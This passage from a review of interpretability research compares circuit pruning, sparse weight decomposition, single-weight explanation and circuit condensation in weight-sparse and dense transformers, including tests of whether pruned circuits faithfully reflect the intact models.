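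Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, found more specific problems. He trained one dense and three sparse two-layer models on simple stories and pruned them for three tasks. On two tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. He counted units, so the advantage Gao and colleagues reported doesn't come only from counting edges. On the third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

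Drori then tested whether the circuits did what the intact models did. One task was to continue a sentence such as "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". Drori replaced the right answers with nonsense: "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 units that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 units for the real task. The search had evidently assembled a behaviour that the model had no reason to learn, much as a supermask does in an untrained network.

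The circuit for the real task also left out part of the original mechanism. In the intact model, an attention head attends back to the name. The pruned circuit contained none of the units that direct this attention, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because it kept only signals that are strong on names and weak elsewhere. Other units changed function, including one that separated questions from statements only in the pruned model.

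Drori's clearest evidence comes from a version of indirect object identification in which the model chooses "him" or "her", as in "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her". He pruned using only sentences about two people of opposite genders. Two rules work on all of these sentences. One matches the pronoun to the first name's gender, and the other chooses the opposite of the second name's gender. The rules disagree when both names have the same gender.

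The intact model chose the right pronoun 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% when they matched, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when the genders matched. These circuits followed the second rule, although all their units and weights came from a model that mostly followed the first.

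These results apply most directly to Drori's version of the pruning method. He set deleted units to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori later suggested that using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 units for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". He also says that his results reveal a flaw in the pruning algorithm and have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising.

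Rescaling of the residual stream, which Rushing and Nanda linked to self-repair, is another possible cause and affects both versions. When most units are deleted, it amplifies the few that remain, so weak contributions can determine the answer. When Drori held the scale at its value in the intact model, the circuits became much larger. They then handled same-gender sentences better in one sparse model but worse in a smaller one, so this change doesn't fully solve the problem. Zhang limited the same amplification in DeiT-III and found that pruned models' circuits look misleadingly small without the limit.

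Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, got a different result when they ran the removal test. They trained their own sparse version of GPT-2 small and selected circuits for four tasks. On indirect object identification and Python documentation completion, removing the selected units barely hurt performance or even improved it. However, only about 68% of the weights were zero, activations were not sparse, and they chose units by a first-order score. Gao and colleagues had found that this kind of score gives much larger circuits than a learned mask. The result shows that some sparsity during training doesn't guarantee a good circuit, but it doesn't contradict the tests on Gao and colleagues' much sparser models.

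Yan and colleagues' own method starts from a trained dense model and rewrites each weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones. When applied to all of GPT-2 small's attention and MLP matrices, it initially gave a loss of 3.90. Further training of the nonzero values reduced the loss to 3.44, about the same as the sparse model's 3.45, and used less than 1% as much text as training the sparse model did. After this step, the circuits were necessary on all four tasks. But there was enough extra training that the circuits may partly describe the adjusted model instead of GPT-2.

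### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed a single weight from an otherwise intact model, rather than searching for circuits, and recorded where in a text the predictions changed. A language model then proposed rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*", and wrote each rule as a short program.

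To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applies and calculated

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight partly restored − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010, and restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.001. That recovers 90% of the increase. Restoring the weight everywhere else should recover little, or the rule has missed places where the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the increase, restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

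The table gives the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed. The strictest test required a rule to pass reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Same text | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

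The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which were trained on the same stories. The sparse one had over six times as many explainable weights as the dense one by the strictest test. Sparsity may not be the only reason, since Drori's sparse models were also at least eight times as wide as his dense one.

A neuron's individual weights can have more specific roles than its overall activity suggests. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers in general, but its nine input weights matter in different cases, including numbers with one, two or three digits.

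This is better evidence of existing structure than a small pruned circuit, because removing one weight from an intact model leaves little room for a new mechanism to form. Testing the rules on new text also guards against choosing a rule that fit by chance from the roughly 100 candidates for each weight. But the method shows only when a weight matters, not what it computes, and it can miss a weight if others compensate for its removal. Even in the most interpretable model, 85% of the nonzero weights failed the strictest test. Some of those weights may have simple roles that the method couldn't express, because the rules had to refer to nearby tokens.

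Dense models may still have comparable functions despite their low figures, because a dense model may spread one function over many weights, none of which has an interpretable role on its own. Sparse training appears to produce a network whose individual weights are easier to explain, and this method reveals some of their roles in that network.

### Training a model until its circuit shrinks

Some researchers start with a dense model and use further training to make it easier to interpret. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a way to make attention sparse throughout a trained model without increasing its pretraining loss. The paper also warns against treating the resulting circuits as complete explanations.

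*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) trains a model further, one behaviour at a time. The method ranks the edges between attention heads and MLP blocks by their estimated effect and cuts the weakest 30%. It then trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, until the remaining edges reproduce the original model's output probabilities. It keeps the cut only if accuracy on the task falls by no more than five percentage points and perplexity on other text rises by no more than 5%. Otherwise it undoes the cut and tries a smaller one.

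Senthil Kumar tested four behaviours in eight models with up to 4 billion parameters. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the condensed circuit had fewer edges than the circuit found by the best standard method that leaves the weights unchanged. The average reduction was 8.1-fold. Running the same search without the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 combinations, by a factor of 7.4 on average. Most of the reduction therefore came from changing the model, not from a better search.

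The smaller circuits allow tests that are impossible on large ones. A circuit with 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, and a computer can try them all. Senthil Kumar did this for 19 circuits and found that 11 contained no smaller subset that still worked. Removing the condensed circuits for indirect object identification reduced median accuracy from 99% to 52%, while removing the same number of random edges left it at 98%.

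Standard circuits from the original models typically contained all of the condensed circuit's edges, compared with 8% of the edges in an equally large random set. In GPT-2 small, the condensed circuit for indirect object identification used 24 attention heads, including 17 of the 26 in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had traced by hand. A standard circuit of similar accuracy used 61 heads, including 25 of those 26. Condensation kept the three main name movers but dropped three of the eight backup name movers. The condensed circuit is easier to read partly because it leaves out some of the original model's redundancy.

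The remaining connections can also perform a larger share of the computation. Senthil Kumar tested this by changing the signal in the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the subject. If the model follows the algorithm that Wang and colleagues described, it should switch to the other name. This happened in 93.0% of cases in the condensed circuit, 73.5% in a standard circuit, and 64.5% in the unmodified model. The condensed circuit therefore follows the published algorithm more closely than GPT-2 does.
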